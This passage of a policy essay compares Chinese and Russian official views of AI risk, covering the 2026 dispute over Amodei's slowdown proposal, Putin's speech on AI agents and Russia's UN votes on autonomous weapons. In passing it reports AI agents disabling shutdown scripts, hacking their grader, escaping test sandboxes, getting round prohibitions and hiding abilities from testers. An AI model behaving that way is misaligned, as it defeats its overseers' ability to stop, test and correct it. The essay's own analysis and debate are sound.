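| Circuit breakers and one-click control (2025) | Expected | Also expected, since a state could use them on any system |
| Users keep the final say over an agent (2026) | Expected | Unnecessary |
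| Models that produce illegal content (all versions) | Beside the point | Expected |
| Foreign export controls as a safety risk (2026) | Beside the point | Expected |
| Innovation as the "first priority" (2026) | Awkward | No conflict |

The first row is the hardest for a sceptic to dismiss, because a censor has no reason to care whether a model deliberately does badly in a mathematics test. The fourth row is just as hard to dismiss for anyone who thinks the frameworks are about AI escaping human control. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, likewise includes the security of the political regime among six risks of AI.

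The two fears may reinforce each other. A party that accepts no rival centre of power has more reason than most to fear an AI that obeys nobody. It may also be more confident that it can stop one, and this confidence seems to prevail. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes policymakers who largely regard AI as powerful but governable. The government can therefore publish warnings about survival in *Qiushi* while dismissing American ones as "fearmongering".

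The explanations differ on what a company has to do. China's binding rules are built mainly to stop a model that discusses banned subjects freely, even if it complies with every test and shutdown. They are less suited to stopping one that never writes a forbidden sentence but conceals its abilities from testers. Political content has driven the rules from the start, and Lu finds that the requirements on foundation models themselves remain modest. This shows which risk the state has put first so far, though a leader can take a distant danger seriously and still regulate the familiar one first. These priorities may change. A foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing of what models can do before their release. A law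 requiring companies to hold back a model that satisfies the censors but fails a shutdown test would be strong evidence that the leaders fear AI itself.

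## The charge that extinction warnings are meant to hold China back

On 14 September 2026, Chinese regulators published a framework listing models that disable their own shutdown scripts. The same day, a foreign ministry spokesperson in Beijing condemned "fear-mongering" about AI when asked about Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic. Two days earlier, Amodei had published an essay asking AI companies to slow down and Washington to keep advanced chips away from China. Several Chinese commentators concluded that his wish to keep chips from China explained his call for a slowdown.

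### The exchange of September 2026

The first warnings came from employees. In July, the month OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government for rules to slow AI development. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because "neither company is acting responsibly". The same day Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared that AI out of human control could destroy humanity within the decade. The translator David Cowhig collected American and Chinese coverage of these warnings in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026).

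Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about how fast AI should be developed. The first was that AI, he wrote, had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can teach them a great deal, he argued, so an extra year or two would be worth having.

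His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, as Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. He did not ask anyone to stop training models.

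In the same essay, Amodei wrote that a "Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wanted to protect models from theft and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He predicted that these measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed with him.

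On 13 September President Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he described such calls as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, as Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports.

Chinese replies began the same weekend, with a *Global Times* editorial on 13 September. Beijing Daily also published the Chinese text, as *瞄准中国AI！美国"科技右翼"端出冷战剧本* (2026) ("Targeting Chinese AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script"). The editorial called the essay a set of containment clauses made to look reasonable. It said Amodei wanted to choke off China's supplies, open a gap and only then seek conditional talks on slowing down together. It grouped the essay with "Silicon Peace", an American initiative that it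 says shuts China out.

The foreign ministry was milder. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that everyone should promote open and inclusive development. Stan's headline attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Beijing, but the phrase is the newspaper's and does not appear in Guo's published remarks. Swaine found the same gap in tone between spokespeople and signed articles. Guo never said that AI is safe, and two of his three complaints, confrontation and vicious competition, concern how states behave towards each other.

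In the week before Amodei's essay, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models, including Anthropic's Claude. China's commerce ministry called this groundless and accused Washington of trying to monopolize the AI industry, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An official who read the essay that Sunday therefore had some reason to see it as the next step in a campaign, even if nobody had coordinated it with the agencies' accusation.

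### The dangers that Chen Yixin ranked first

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also published an essay on 13 September, in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration. News reports set it beside Amodei's, but it is almost certainly not a reply, since a minister's signed article in an official magazine takes longer than a day to prepare. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reports that Chen had already warned in *Qiushi* in April that military AI was becoming a main front in the rivalry of the great powers. His September essay shows what the head of China's main intelligence agency was worried about before Amodei's essay appeared.

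Chen's list has six dangers, in this order:

1. Political security. "Hostile forces" use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and on a large scale, which threatens the political system and its ideology.
2. Cyberattacks. AI finds software flaws and strings together attacks automatically. Chen names two American models as landmarks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
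3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign agencies mine Chinese data, and Chinese users type sensitive material into foreign products.
4. Monopoly. "Certain countries" use blacklists, technology controls and closed models, in the name of national security, to hold others back.
5. Disorder in government and society. Opaque algorithms spread bias, automated decisions blur responsibility, and the law lags behind.
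6. Warfare. Chen cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran as one in which AI moved from a supporting role to a key one.

Chen's list does not include loss of control. Thorbecke observes in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that the essay never mentions human extinction and that its first concern is damage to social stability. In most of Chen's examples, someone uses a working AI system against China. Chen and Amodei each describe the other country's AI as a danger, and Chen's second item includes a product of Amodei's company.

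His remedies follow from the list. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wants a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning, specific laws on AI research and use, and more work on Chinese chips and software. He also says he firmly opposes "hegemonism and technological barriers". In the opening part, which Cowhig translated, Chen calls innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline requirement. Most of this does not depend on the risk that AI could escape control.

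His ministry does address the subject. Four days later it released details of a case that China News Service reported under the headline *AI"劫持"网站并偷建"地下论坛" 国安部披露细节* (2026) ("AI 'hijacks' websites and secretly builds an 'underground forum': State Security Ministry discloses details"). The headline presents AI itself as the culprit, but the wording alone doesn't show whether people were directing it.

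### Doom as news and doom as policy

Chinese readers could read about the American warnings without being told they were a plot. On 10 September Guangming Online, the website of a Party newspaper, carried a *Global Times* report about an American "Doomsday Warning" that AI beyond human control might one day wipe out humanity. The passage Cowhig translates follows Axios closely and makes no accusation about motives. It includes both the fear of destruction within the decade and the researchers' caveat that they saw no imminent threat of that kind.

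Three days later the same newspaper published the "Cold War" editorial. The warnings behind the two articles described much the same danger, but the second came from a company head and contained measures against China. Genre explains part of the difference in treatment, because news reports usually leave judgement to editorials. Still, the policy angered *Global Times* more than the warning did, since the editorial grants that rapid progress in AI has brought security risks and a danger of losing control, and calls these a global problem for all of humanity.

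Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presented Guo's remarks as a response to company heads who had called for slowing AI development, and left out the chip restrictions. It attributed their call to mounting fears of "misuse", though Amodei's essay lists loss of control before misuse among the risks. A foreigner who read only this short English item would think that China had rejected the idea of a slowdown itself and that the company heads were worried about criminals.

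### The premises of the charge

A more detailed case came from Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a report of 14 September built on interviews with three Chinese specialists. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. The people who issue the warnings gain from limits on their rivals.
2. The remedies they propose single out China.
3. So the warnings are instruments for keeping China behind.

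Anthropic plainly has a commercial interest in the warnings. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that cheap, freely downloadable Chinese models threaten the company's closed ones, and that Amodei wants restrictions to protect its advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that if the public believes a technology will decide the future of civilisation, its maker looks like "strategic infrastructure", with a higher valuation and higher barriers against newcomers. Fear alone would bring these benefits, even without measures against China.

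American critics also point to Anthropic's commercial interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Anthropic is winning the race it complains about, is preparing to sell shares to the public and has boasted of a potential $30 trillion market. But Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. *Global Times* wrote that *The Atlantic* "raised similar questions" about Amodei, but the lines it quoted from the magazine describe what sceptics and accelerationists think.

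The first premise does not hold for others who gave the same warning. Coxon gave up a job at one of the most valuable AI companies and blamed both of his former employers. The employees who signed the July letter asked for rules that would bind their own companies. So the premise applies to company heads, but only in part, since Amodei also promised to let outsiders observe Anthropic's work. That promise is a smaller sacrifice than a halt would be, and he expects a coordinated slowdown to preserve both commercial advantage and the American lead.

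For the second premise it helps to separate the parts of Amodei's package.

| Proposal | Who bears most of the cost | Would it make sense if AI could never escape control? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside companies | American companies, Anthropic first | Much less |
| Limits on the pace of progress in democracies | American companies | Much less |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Both sides | Much less |
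| No advanced chips or chipmaking tools for China | China, and foreign firms that sell to it | Yes |
| Action against distillation | Chinese developers | Yes |
| Protection of models from theft | Anyone who would steal them | Yes |

*Global Times* counted twelve mentions of China in the essay but omitted that the first two steps fall on American firms. It is right about the chip measures, and their history supports it. In a *Wall Street Journal* article in January 2025, Amodei (2025) was already asking the incoming Trump administration for strong export controls to preserve a lead for the United States and "the free world". In December 2025 Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the US Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. In a paper published in May 2026, Anthropic said that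 democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Party to catch up. By the time of the September warnings, Anthropic had been defending the controls on other grounds for at least twenty months, so it did not need the warnings to justify them.

This history is evidence for the second step of the charge but against the third. If the company had wanted only chip limits, it could have kept asking for them. By also asking for a slowdown of its own industry, it provoked the president and gave its American competitors a reason to examine its motives.

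There is a more sympathetic explanation for why Amodei combined the two requests. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and take twelve extra months for safety work while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Americans would end up four months behind, unless China also paused for twelve months or a chip shortage delayed it by at least four. Anyone who thinks a Chinese lead would be disastrous will want to secure the delay before relying on an agreement. On this reasoning, the controls serve safety only if the leader uses its lead for safety work and a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one. Chinese officials have no reason to accept the second condition, and Trump had given them reason to doubt the first by saying that he meant to win.

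### Whether the risk is unreal or the remedy unacceptable

Someone who accepts the charge could conclude that AI cannot escape human control, or at least that nobody needs to worry about it. They could also draw the quite different conclusion that China should refuse what Amodei proposes.

The premises give almost no support to the first conclusion. A firm that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but that doesn't make fires any less real. The premises do justify giving less weight to claims that rest only on the seller's word. Amodei's forecast of a captured internet within six to twelve months is one such claim, and a sceptic may reasonably set it aside until someone without a stake in the outcome confirms it. The Hugging Face break-in is better supported, because it happened at a competitor, OpenAI, which did not want the embarrassment, and Chinese commentators accept that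 it took place.

Most of those who made the charge in public did not dismiss the danger either. The editorial referred to a problem for all of humanity, and Liu told *Global Times* that people should take long-term risks seriously. Xiao had opened a June 2026 collection from Tsinghua CISS with an essay calling AI safety a subject that Chinese-American relations should not neglect. Xiao rightly treats Amodei's motives and the reality of the danger as separate questions.

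The second conclusion has much better support and does not depend on the first premise. A government has reason to refuse a plan that keeps its companies permanently behind, even if the person proposing it is sincere. But this is a reason to refuse only the measures that have that effect. The plan's origin is no reason to reject outside evaluators in laboratories or a slowdown that both countries could verify, and China might ask for these itself.

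*Global Times* adds that excluding China would raise the danger of losing control, because splitting the industry makes everyone's trial and error more costly. That may be true of safety research, which engineers do less well when they cannot talk to each other. The argument is less convincing for chips, because developers with fewer chips build powerful systems more slowly. The newspaper also wrote that "controlling the pace" loses its meaning if China is left out, which comes close to admitting that it could mean something if China were included.

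### Replies, and answers to them

Defenders of the warnings can point out that Chinese officials describe the same danger. On 1 September, eleven days before Amodei's essay, Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration told a press conference that an "extreme loss-of-control risk" was appearing and called for high vigilance. CCTV News' *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) ("Cyberspace Administration: AI currently faces five kinds of security risk") reports Wang's evidence that agents under test had escaped their isolated environments, got round safety limits and attacked real production systems. Amodei used much the same evidence. The framework published on 14 September and the *Qiushi* essay of November went further.

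This reply refutes the claim that loss of control is an American invention. It gives less support to Amodei's remedy, because Wang's list ends with "technological hegemony", under which Wang put export controls, the spreading of foreign values through training data, and false test reports that smear other countries' models. The complaint about test reports deserves more attention than it has had, because governments could not check an agreement on AI without tests, and a country that regards foreign tests as propaganda is unlikely to accept their results.

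Another reply to the charge is that Trump denounced the warnings as a conspiracy that would help China, which would be strange if they were a tool of American strategy. This is evidence against the idea that Washington and the companies planned the warnings together. It doesn't rule out the weaker claim made by Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator whom *Global Times* also interviewed, that Amodei speaks for some Americans, including some officials, who want to contain China. Trump's position may also make matters worse from Beijing's point of view. If Washington keeps the chip restrictions and rejects the slowdown, only the half of Amodei's plan that harms China takes effect, whatever he intended.

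Earlier American policy offers some support for this fear. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's chip restrictions partly to concern about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Officials believed that the first country to build it would gain irreversible dominance. Their concern was about who would control the technology, and people who spread alarm about powerful AI for other reasons helped make that concern respectable.

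Many people who warn of extinction also want measures that would treat the two countries alike. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that most of those who discuss a complete pause want a mutual one, and cites the campaign group Pause AI, which wants a treaty that China signs too. In April 2026 the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin joined Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in London. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they warned in a statement that groups with limited skills might acquire some state-level means of cyberattack within a year, and asked countries to act together. That warning concerned misuse, but it shows that Chinese scientists can sign an alarming forecast when the proposed remedy is joint. In September the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, went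 further and urged the two governments to discuss both loss of control and the pace of development.

But these people do not run the companies or write the export rules, and even their allies often argue in terms of the race. *Astral Codex Ten* defends safety rules by arguing that they would weaken the United States' position against China by only about one or two per cent, from a starting point of ten times as much computing power. The argument that reassures an American senator is, to a Chinese official, another promise that safety will leave the American lead intact.

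The Chinese scholar Liu complains that Amodei puts AI safety, national security, industrial competition and commercial interest into one framework. A year earlier another Chinese scholar, Dong, argued more generally that states and companies now compete to define AI risk, choosing a story first and then looking for technical threats to fit it. In Dong's account, American talk of existential risk makes Silicon Valley both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. Dong applies the same analysis to Europe's "trustworthy AI" and to China's own slogan that AI safety is a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Including China in the analysis makes Dong's argument more persuasive than the *Global Times* version. Dong adds that admitting all this "doesn't mean denying reality".

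One part of Dong's case is weak because rivals can agree that something might kill them all and still fight over who must give up what. Dong asks why even survival cannot unite humanity if the threat is truly existential, and takes this failure as a clue that the warnings are part of the competition. But Dong also describes the dangers of nuclear weapons as stark and objective, and the United States and the Soviet Union still built tens of thousands of them.

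People in Beijing will find it hard to tell a call for safety from a call for American primacy when one essay contains both. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research centre, wonders what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to the most advanced computing power. One way to tell the two motives apart would be an offer to ease chip limits in return for a slowdown that both sides could verify. Someone who feared losing control of AI above all would at least consider making that offer, which someone who wanted only primacy would never do.

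The suspicion has spread to people who also fear AI. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely read post of 13 September by Liu Shengyu, an engineer at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match his best work within a year and says he has no choice but to join a "cruel arms race", since other firms would build the same models without him. He dreads a future in which a few companies keep the strongest AI for a tiny minority. He trusts neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to prevent this, so he wants the most advanced models to be open and cheap for everyone. Amodei would call that reckless, with some reason, since Chinese regulators admit that developers cannot repair every copy of an open model after release.

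## Russia: AI danger as foreign dominance

Russian leaders distrust the same American companies as Chinese leaders do, but Russia is in a much weaker position. It has its own language models, such as GigaChat from the state-controlled bank Sber, but none that rivals the best American or Chinese ones, and Western sanctions restrict its access to chips and software. Russian warnings about AI are mainly about who controls it and whose values it carries, and only marginally about AI acting against everyone's wishes.

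The Russian case can be set out as an argument:

1. An AI system serves the people who build and run it.
2. The strongest systems belong to foreign companies, many of them in hostile countries.
3. Their owners could switch the systems off, use them covertly against Russia or shape how Russians think.
4. So Russia is safe only with models that it builds and checks itself.

This argument's first step departs from the extinction argument, whose second premise is that an AI may pursue goals its makers never intended.

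### The speech of 26 November 2026

President Vladimir Putin made most of this case at AI Journey, Sber's annual conference in Moscow, where he said that AI had reached "a qualitatively different level of autonomy". According to RIA Novosti's *Putin: AI has reached a qualitatively different level of autonomy* (2026), he explained that models which only answered questions a couple of years ago now act as the brain of AI agents that plan their work, operate other devices, and find and correct their own mistakes. He described these agents as working toward goals set by humans, so his account covers AI's growing ability but not the possibility of its goals diverging from human ones.

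When Putin turned to safety, he said that AI could become an even more powerful tool in human hands, for creation or for harm, including in military affairs. RIA Novosti's headline used "weapon" (*oruzhie*) instead of "tool" (*orudie*). The Russian words differ by one letter, but someone who read only the headline would miss that Putin was also talking about benefits. Both words describe AI as something people use.

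Most of Putin's examples of harm involved misuse. He said that AI multiplies people's mistakes and malicious acts as well as their abilities, and that the number of incidents involving AI is increasing several-fold. The state television report *Putin: incidents involving AI are on the rise* (Vesti, 2026) adds that he mentioned "black October", specialists' name for October 2026, when cyberattacks using AI surged.

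Putin said that Russia should define which steps AI agents may not take without human control. He then warned that agents are becoming cleverer and "more cunning", and that they try to get round certain prohibitions. This passage, quoted in Life.ru's *Putin calls for limits on the independent actions of AI agents* (2026), is the closest he came to describing loss of control. Chinese regulators had listed similar behaviour in September. The limits Putin proposed are also prohibitions, so agents might try to get round them too. Preventing that would take tests of whether agents obey and a way to stop those that don't, but Putin told listeners only to "bear this in mind".

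Requiring human approval for some steps would make sense even if AI could never escape control. In the same speech, Putin proposed working out how people could make and carry out deals with the help of AI. A court needs to know who is responsible for a contract, whether or not the software can outwit people.

Putin said Russia must not end up in a situation where someone abroad will "press a button, and everything stops working", or where outsiders secretly run a program in their own interests. Kommersant's *Putin: AI must not be used against Russia* (2026) reports that he reminded the audience of "partners" who "simply left" and put Russian businesses in a difficult position. He meant the foreign firms that pulled out after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

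Putin also warned of foreign influence, arguing that a model trained on alien values "imperceptibly suggests" them to millions of people and shapes their consciousness. He asked state bodies, universities and cultural institutions to digitise more material for training Russian models, and Kommersant reports that he called this a matter of the sovereignty of "our thinking". He wanted Russia to preserve its identity but also to demonstrate that its values are better, which is hard to describe as defence.

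In Putin's account, AI safety is largely a matter of jurisdiction. RT's *Putin: Russia must itself control the safety of its AI models* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we ourselves need to determine the requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour" of Russian foundation models. He also proposed updating the national AI strategy to run until 2036.

*Putin orders protection of Russians from AI threats* (2026), in the Russian parliament's newspaper *Parlamentskaya Gazeta*, reported that Putin wanted effective protection for the state, critical infrastructure, citizens and business, but without "excessive bans" or attempts to block technology. He was not calling for a slowdown. Foreign readers may have received an even more positive version, since *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), published in English by Sputnik, a state outlet aimed at foreigners,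 led with his wish to see AI in every area of the economy and daily life.

### Sovereign AI as a reply to the warning

Sovereign AI means models, data and computing that a state controls and that no foreign power can switch off or steer. It is a reasonable response to the dangers Putin described at most length. Foreign suppliers did withdraw, though he left out the war that caused them to, and a bank that runs its own model on its own servers does not depend on a company in California.

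Putin's claim that models carry values also has some evidence behind it. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked models to describe well-known political figures and found that Western and non-Western models judged the same people differently. The study does not show how far users absorb those values. The claim also applies to Russian models, which would carry the values that the Russian state prefers.

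Sovereign AI is a much weaker answer to the extinction argument. A model trained only on Russian texts can still learn the wrong goal, as the coin-collecting agent in the 2026 international safety report did without any foreign influence. A Russian model also would not protect Russia from an American or Chinese system that escaped human control. The best argument for sovereign AI here is that a regulator can inspect and stop only the systems within its reach, so a state that runs its own models can at least oversee them, though it may not do so.

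The button in Putin's speech resembles something safety researchers badly want, a reliable way to turn off a dangerous system. Putin fears that such a switch exists and that foreigners control it, much as Iranian officials fear that an international safety regulator might restrict their access to AI. Both Putin and the researchers could be satisfied if each state controlled the switch for its own systems. That arrangement would fail if a system escaped the control of the state that ran it, or if a government chose not to use the switch.

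Russian AI is less independent than the speech suggests. T-Bank, a large Russian bank that has exhibited its AI work to Putin at the same conference, released models in late 2024 built on Qwen, a freely downloadable model from China's Alibaba. A few weeks later Putin ordered the government and Sber to cooperate more closely with China on AI. He seems to accept dependence on a friendly foreign state, at least for now, so his fear appears to be of Western dominance in particular. Russia lacks the computing power to build a large model from scratch. In November 2026 Putin asked for partnerships between the state and business to build data centres quickly, and for large and small nuclear power plants to support AI.

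### From ruling the world to digital totalitarianism

Putin made his best-known statement on AI on 1 September 2017, when he told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Elon Musk replied a few days later that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. Westerners have since quoted Putin's statement as proof of an AI race, and Putin himself recalled it in 2026.

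In less familiar parts of his 2017 remarks, Putin spoke of threats that are hard to predict, said it would be very undesirable for anyone to gain a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead. He still believes that AI gives power to whoever is ahead, but the power he described to students in 2017 was something Russia might win, and by 2026 he was talking mostly about what others could do to Russia because they were ahead.

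The change was under way by November 2023, six months after the extinction statement. At that year's AI Journey conference, Putin cited Western control of the technology as the reason for Russia to invest more in it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Putin to Boost AI Work in Russia to Fight ‘Dangerous’ Western Monopoly*. At the 2025 conference he stressed the need to protect sovereign research and cautioned against too much AI in processes such as education. TASS's *Putin does not use AI in his daily routine* adds that, according to his spokesman, Putin does not use AI in his own work. In April 2026 he told Russian technology companies at the Kremlin that AI directly affects the country's competitiveness and technological independence, according to Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026).

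Putin departed from this pattern in an earlier interview, with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson in February 2024. He said nobody could stop research on AI or genetics, just as nobody could have stopped gunpowder. But he recalled that the nuclear powers began to negotiate once they felt a threat to their existence, and he expected states to reach an agreement on AI once they understood that its uncontrolled development was dangerous. He didn't blame a foreign country for this danger, and he didn't say what would convince governments that the time for an agreement had come.

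He moved slightly closer to it in autumn 2026, when he proposed international rules for the use of AI at the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual meeting of Russian and foreign experts. According to Life.ru, he argued that the technology develops too fast for anyone to predict the consequences, so states should write the rules in advance. This supports early action better than his position in the Carlson interview, which would have states wait until they recognise the threat.

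On 1 October 2026 Putin also warned of "digital totalitarianism". The phrase fits his idea of AI as a tool that people control, since it describes some people ruling others. It builds on his earlier complaints about American technology companies. In January 2021 he told the World Economic Forum that the largest digital platforms were in some respects already competing with states.

Russia is poorly placed to make this accusation. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated the privacy and freedom of expression of Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a detained protester. The police had apparently used facial recognition to find and arrest him. Such a tool harms people when it works as its owners intend, and here the owners were Russian. Putin may still be right about foreign companies, but the case suggests that he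 objects less to digital control than to control by outsiders.

### Polyansky at the Security Council

In September 2025 Dmitry Polyansky, then Russia's deputy envoy to the United Nations, gave the strongest warning from a Russian official when he told the Security Council that a race in AI could threaten the existence of humanity. Two years earlier, at the Council's first meeting on AI, he had doubted that the Council should take up the subject and preferred to leave it to years of expert discussion elsewhere. He had also said the threat came less from AI itself than from its irresponsible promoters in Western democracies.

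The 2025 warning shares the extinction argument's conclusion and its fourth premise, that competition makes disaster more likely. The steps between them matter more, because a race could end humanity in two ways. Hurried developers could lose control of a superintelligence, or rival states could put AI into their weapons and blunder into a nuclear war. The second route doesn't require misaligned goals and is more familiar to a diplomat from a nuclear power. A warning about a race is compatible with either route, so it is weak evidence that Moscow fears superintelligence.

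Russian warnings blame those who are racing to build AI. Russia is well behind the leaders, so it gives up very little by condemning the race, and a general slowdown would help it catch up. Self-interest doesn't make the warning false, just as it didn't when American company heads gave theirs. But Russia's behaviour in areas where it is strong, above all weapons, is better evidence of how seriously it takes the danger than its speeches about AI.

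### Votes and weapons

In December 2022 Putin told his defence chiefs that the most effective weapons systems work quickly and almost automatically, and asked for AI at every level of military decision-making. Russian companies signed a national code of AI ethics in 2021, but it covers only civilian uses. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, could search for and choose targets by itself. According to the Ukrainians, it ran on a computing module from the American company Nvidia, which suggests that Russia's technological sovereignty is limited.

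Russia's votes in the UN General Assembly draw a fairly clear line between military and civilian AI.

| Text | Date | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons: collect states' views | December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Against |
| Safe and trustworthy civilian AI | March 2024 | No vote | No vote | No vote | Joined the consensus |
| Autonomous weapons: hold consultations in New York | December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Against |
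| Military AI and international security | December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, vote in committee | November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| Members of a UN scientific panel on AI | February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | For |

These were mild texts. None banned a weapon, and the first mainly asked the Secretary-General to gather opinions and write a report. North Korea was the only country to join Russia in opposing the December 2024 text on military AI. In November 2025, the United States joined Russia in voting against the text on autonomous weapons. In the same session, both countries opposed a resolution on the risks of putting AI into systems that command nuclear weapons. About two months earlier, Polyansky had told the Security Council that an AI race could threaten humanity.

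Russian diplomats say that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that talks belong in Geneva, where experts from the main military powers have discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The argument has merit, since rules that the main military powers ignore would achieve little. But the Geneva talks work by consensus, so Russia can block any outcome there, whereas other countries can outvote it in New York.

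Moscow accepts in principle that humans should control weapons, but insists that each state should decide what form that control takes. Under such a rule, two countries could both promise human control while one of them let a drone pick its own targets. Putin took the same position on civilian AI, saying that Russia must set its own requirements for the safety and behaviour of its models.

The votes are only weak direct evidence of Russia's views on superintelligence, because a government could reject limits on drones, which it needs in a war, and still want limits on systems that might kill everyone. They are a fair test of the narrower claim that Russia wants to restrain an AI arms race, and they mostly count against it. Russia's vote for the scientific panel is slight evidence the other way, since its main rival, the United States, voted against the panel. But Russia gave up almost nothing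 by supporting it.

### What researchers found in Russian debates

The most relevant academic work is about weapons. *Great Power Identity in Russia's Position on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), by the military AI researcher Anna Nadibaidze, attributes Russia's resistance to new rules in the Geneva talks partly to its idea of itself as a great power, which expects to help write the rules and refuses to have others impose them. Unlike military advantage alone, this self-image explains why Russia stays in the talks and values them while opposing most of what they might produce.

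*Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (2022), Nadibaidze's report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, covers the wider debate among Russian officials and military writers. They tended to treat AI as something a great power must have to avoid falling behind. The same fear runs through Putin's speeches on civilian AI, from his remark about the ruler of the world to his remark about the foreign button.

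Both studies appeared before ChatGPT and the extinction statement, and neither was designed to measure how Russians think about superintelligence. They show that the theme of sovereignty is older than the warnings, so Russian officials are unlikely to have invented it in response. More likely, officials fitted the warnings into an existing way of thinking about technology.

### Scientists and the Patriarch

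Some Russians accept the extinction argument. Albert Efimov, who signed the 2023 statement, had led robotics research at Sber, the bank that hosts Putin's annual AI speech. Alexey Turchin, an independent researcher, has written on global catastrophic risks for many years. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which he wrote with David Denkenberger, classifies the ways AI might kill humanity, including some that don't require superintelligence. Neither Efimov nor Turchin has the backing of a powerful institution, whereas several Chinese scientists with the same fears advise their government.

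Patriarch Kirill, head of the Russian Orthodox Church, is the most alarmed figure with a large audience. A few hours before Putin spoke on 26 November, Kirill told the World Russian People's Council, a nationalist forum close to the Church, that scientists who develop neural networks were warning that AI might escape control. He thought they had serious reasons. He said AI might decide that people are a "superfluous link" in the chain of production, and that the prophecy of the apocalypse seemed closer than ever. Vesti's *Patriarch Kirill: AI may decide that people are superfluous* (2026) carried these remarks.

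Kirill comes much nearer to the Western warning than Putin did. He describes an AI that reaches its own conclusion about humanity, and he considers AI more powerful than nuclear energy. His remedy is quite different, though. Kommersant's *Patriarch Kirill links the approach of the apocalypse to AI* (2026) reports his view that people can keep AI under their command only through will and morality, and that only faith in God gives them the chance to do so. He argued that because Russia still has a "religious view" of the world, it will not let neural networks overcome human reason, and its people bear a responsibility to the whole world.

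Faith might affect which systems people choose to build, but it does not help them detect a model that hides its abilities from testers, and the argument gives no reason to think a Russian engineer would detect one sooner than an American. Kirill accepts that AI is dangerous but presents the remedy as a national mission, claiming that Russia is morally equipped to save others. Putin's wish to prove the superiority of Russian values is a more secular version of the same idea.

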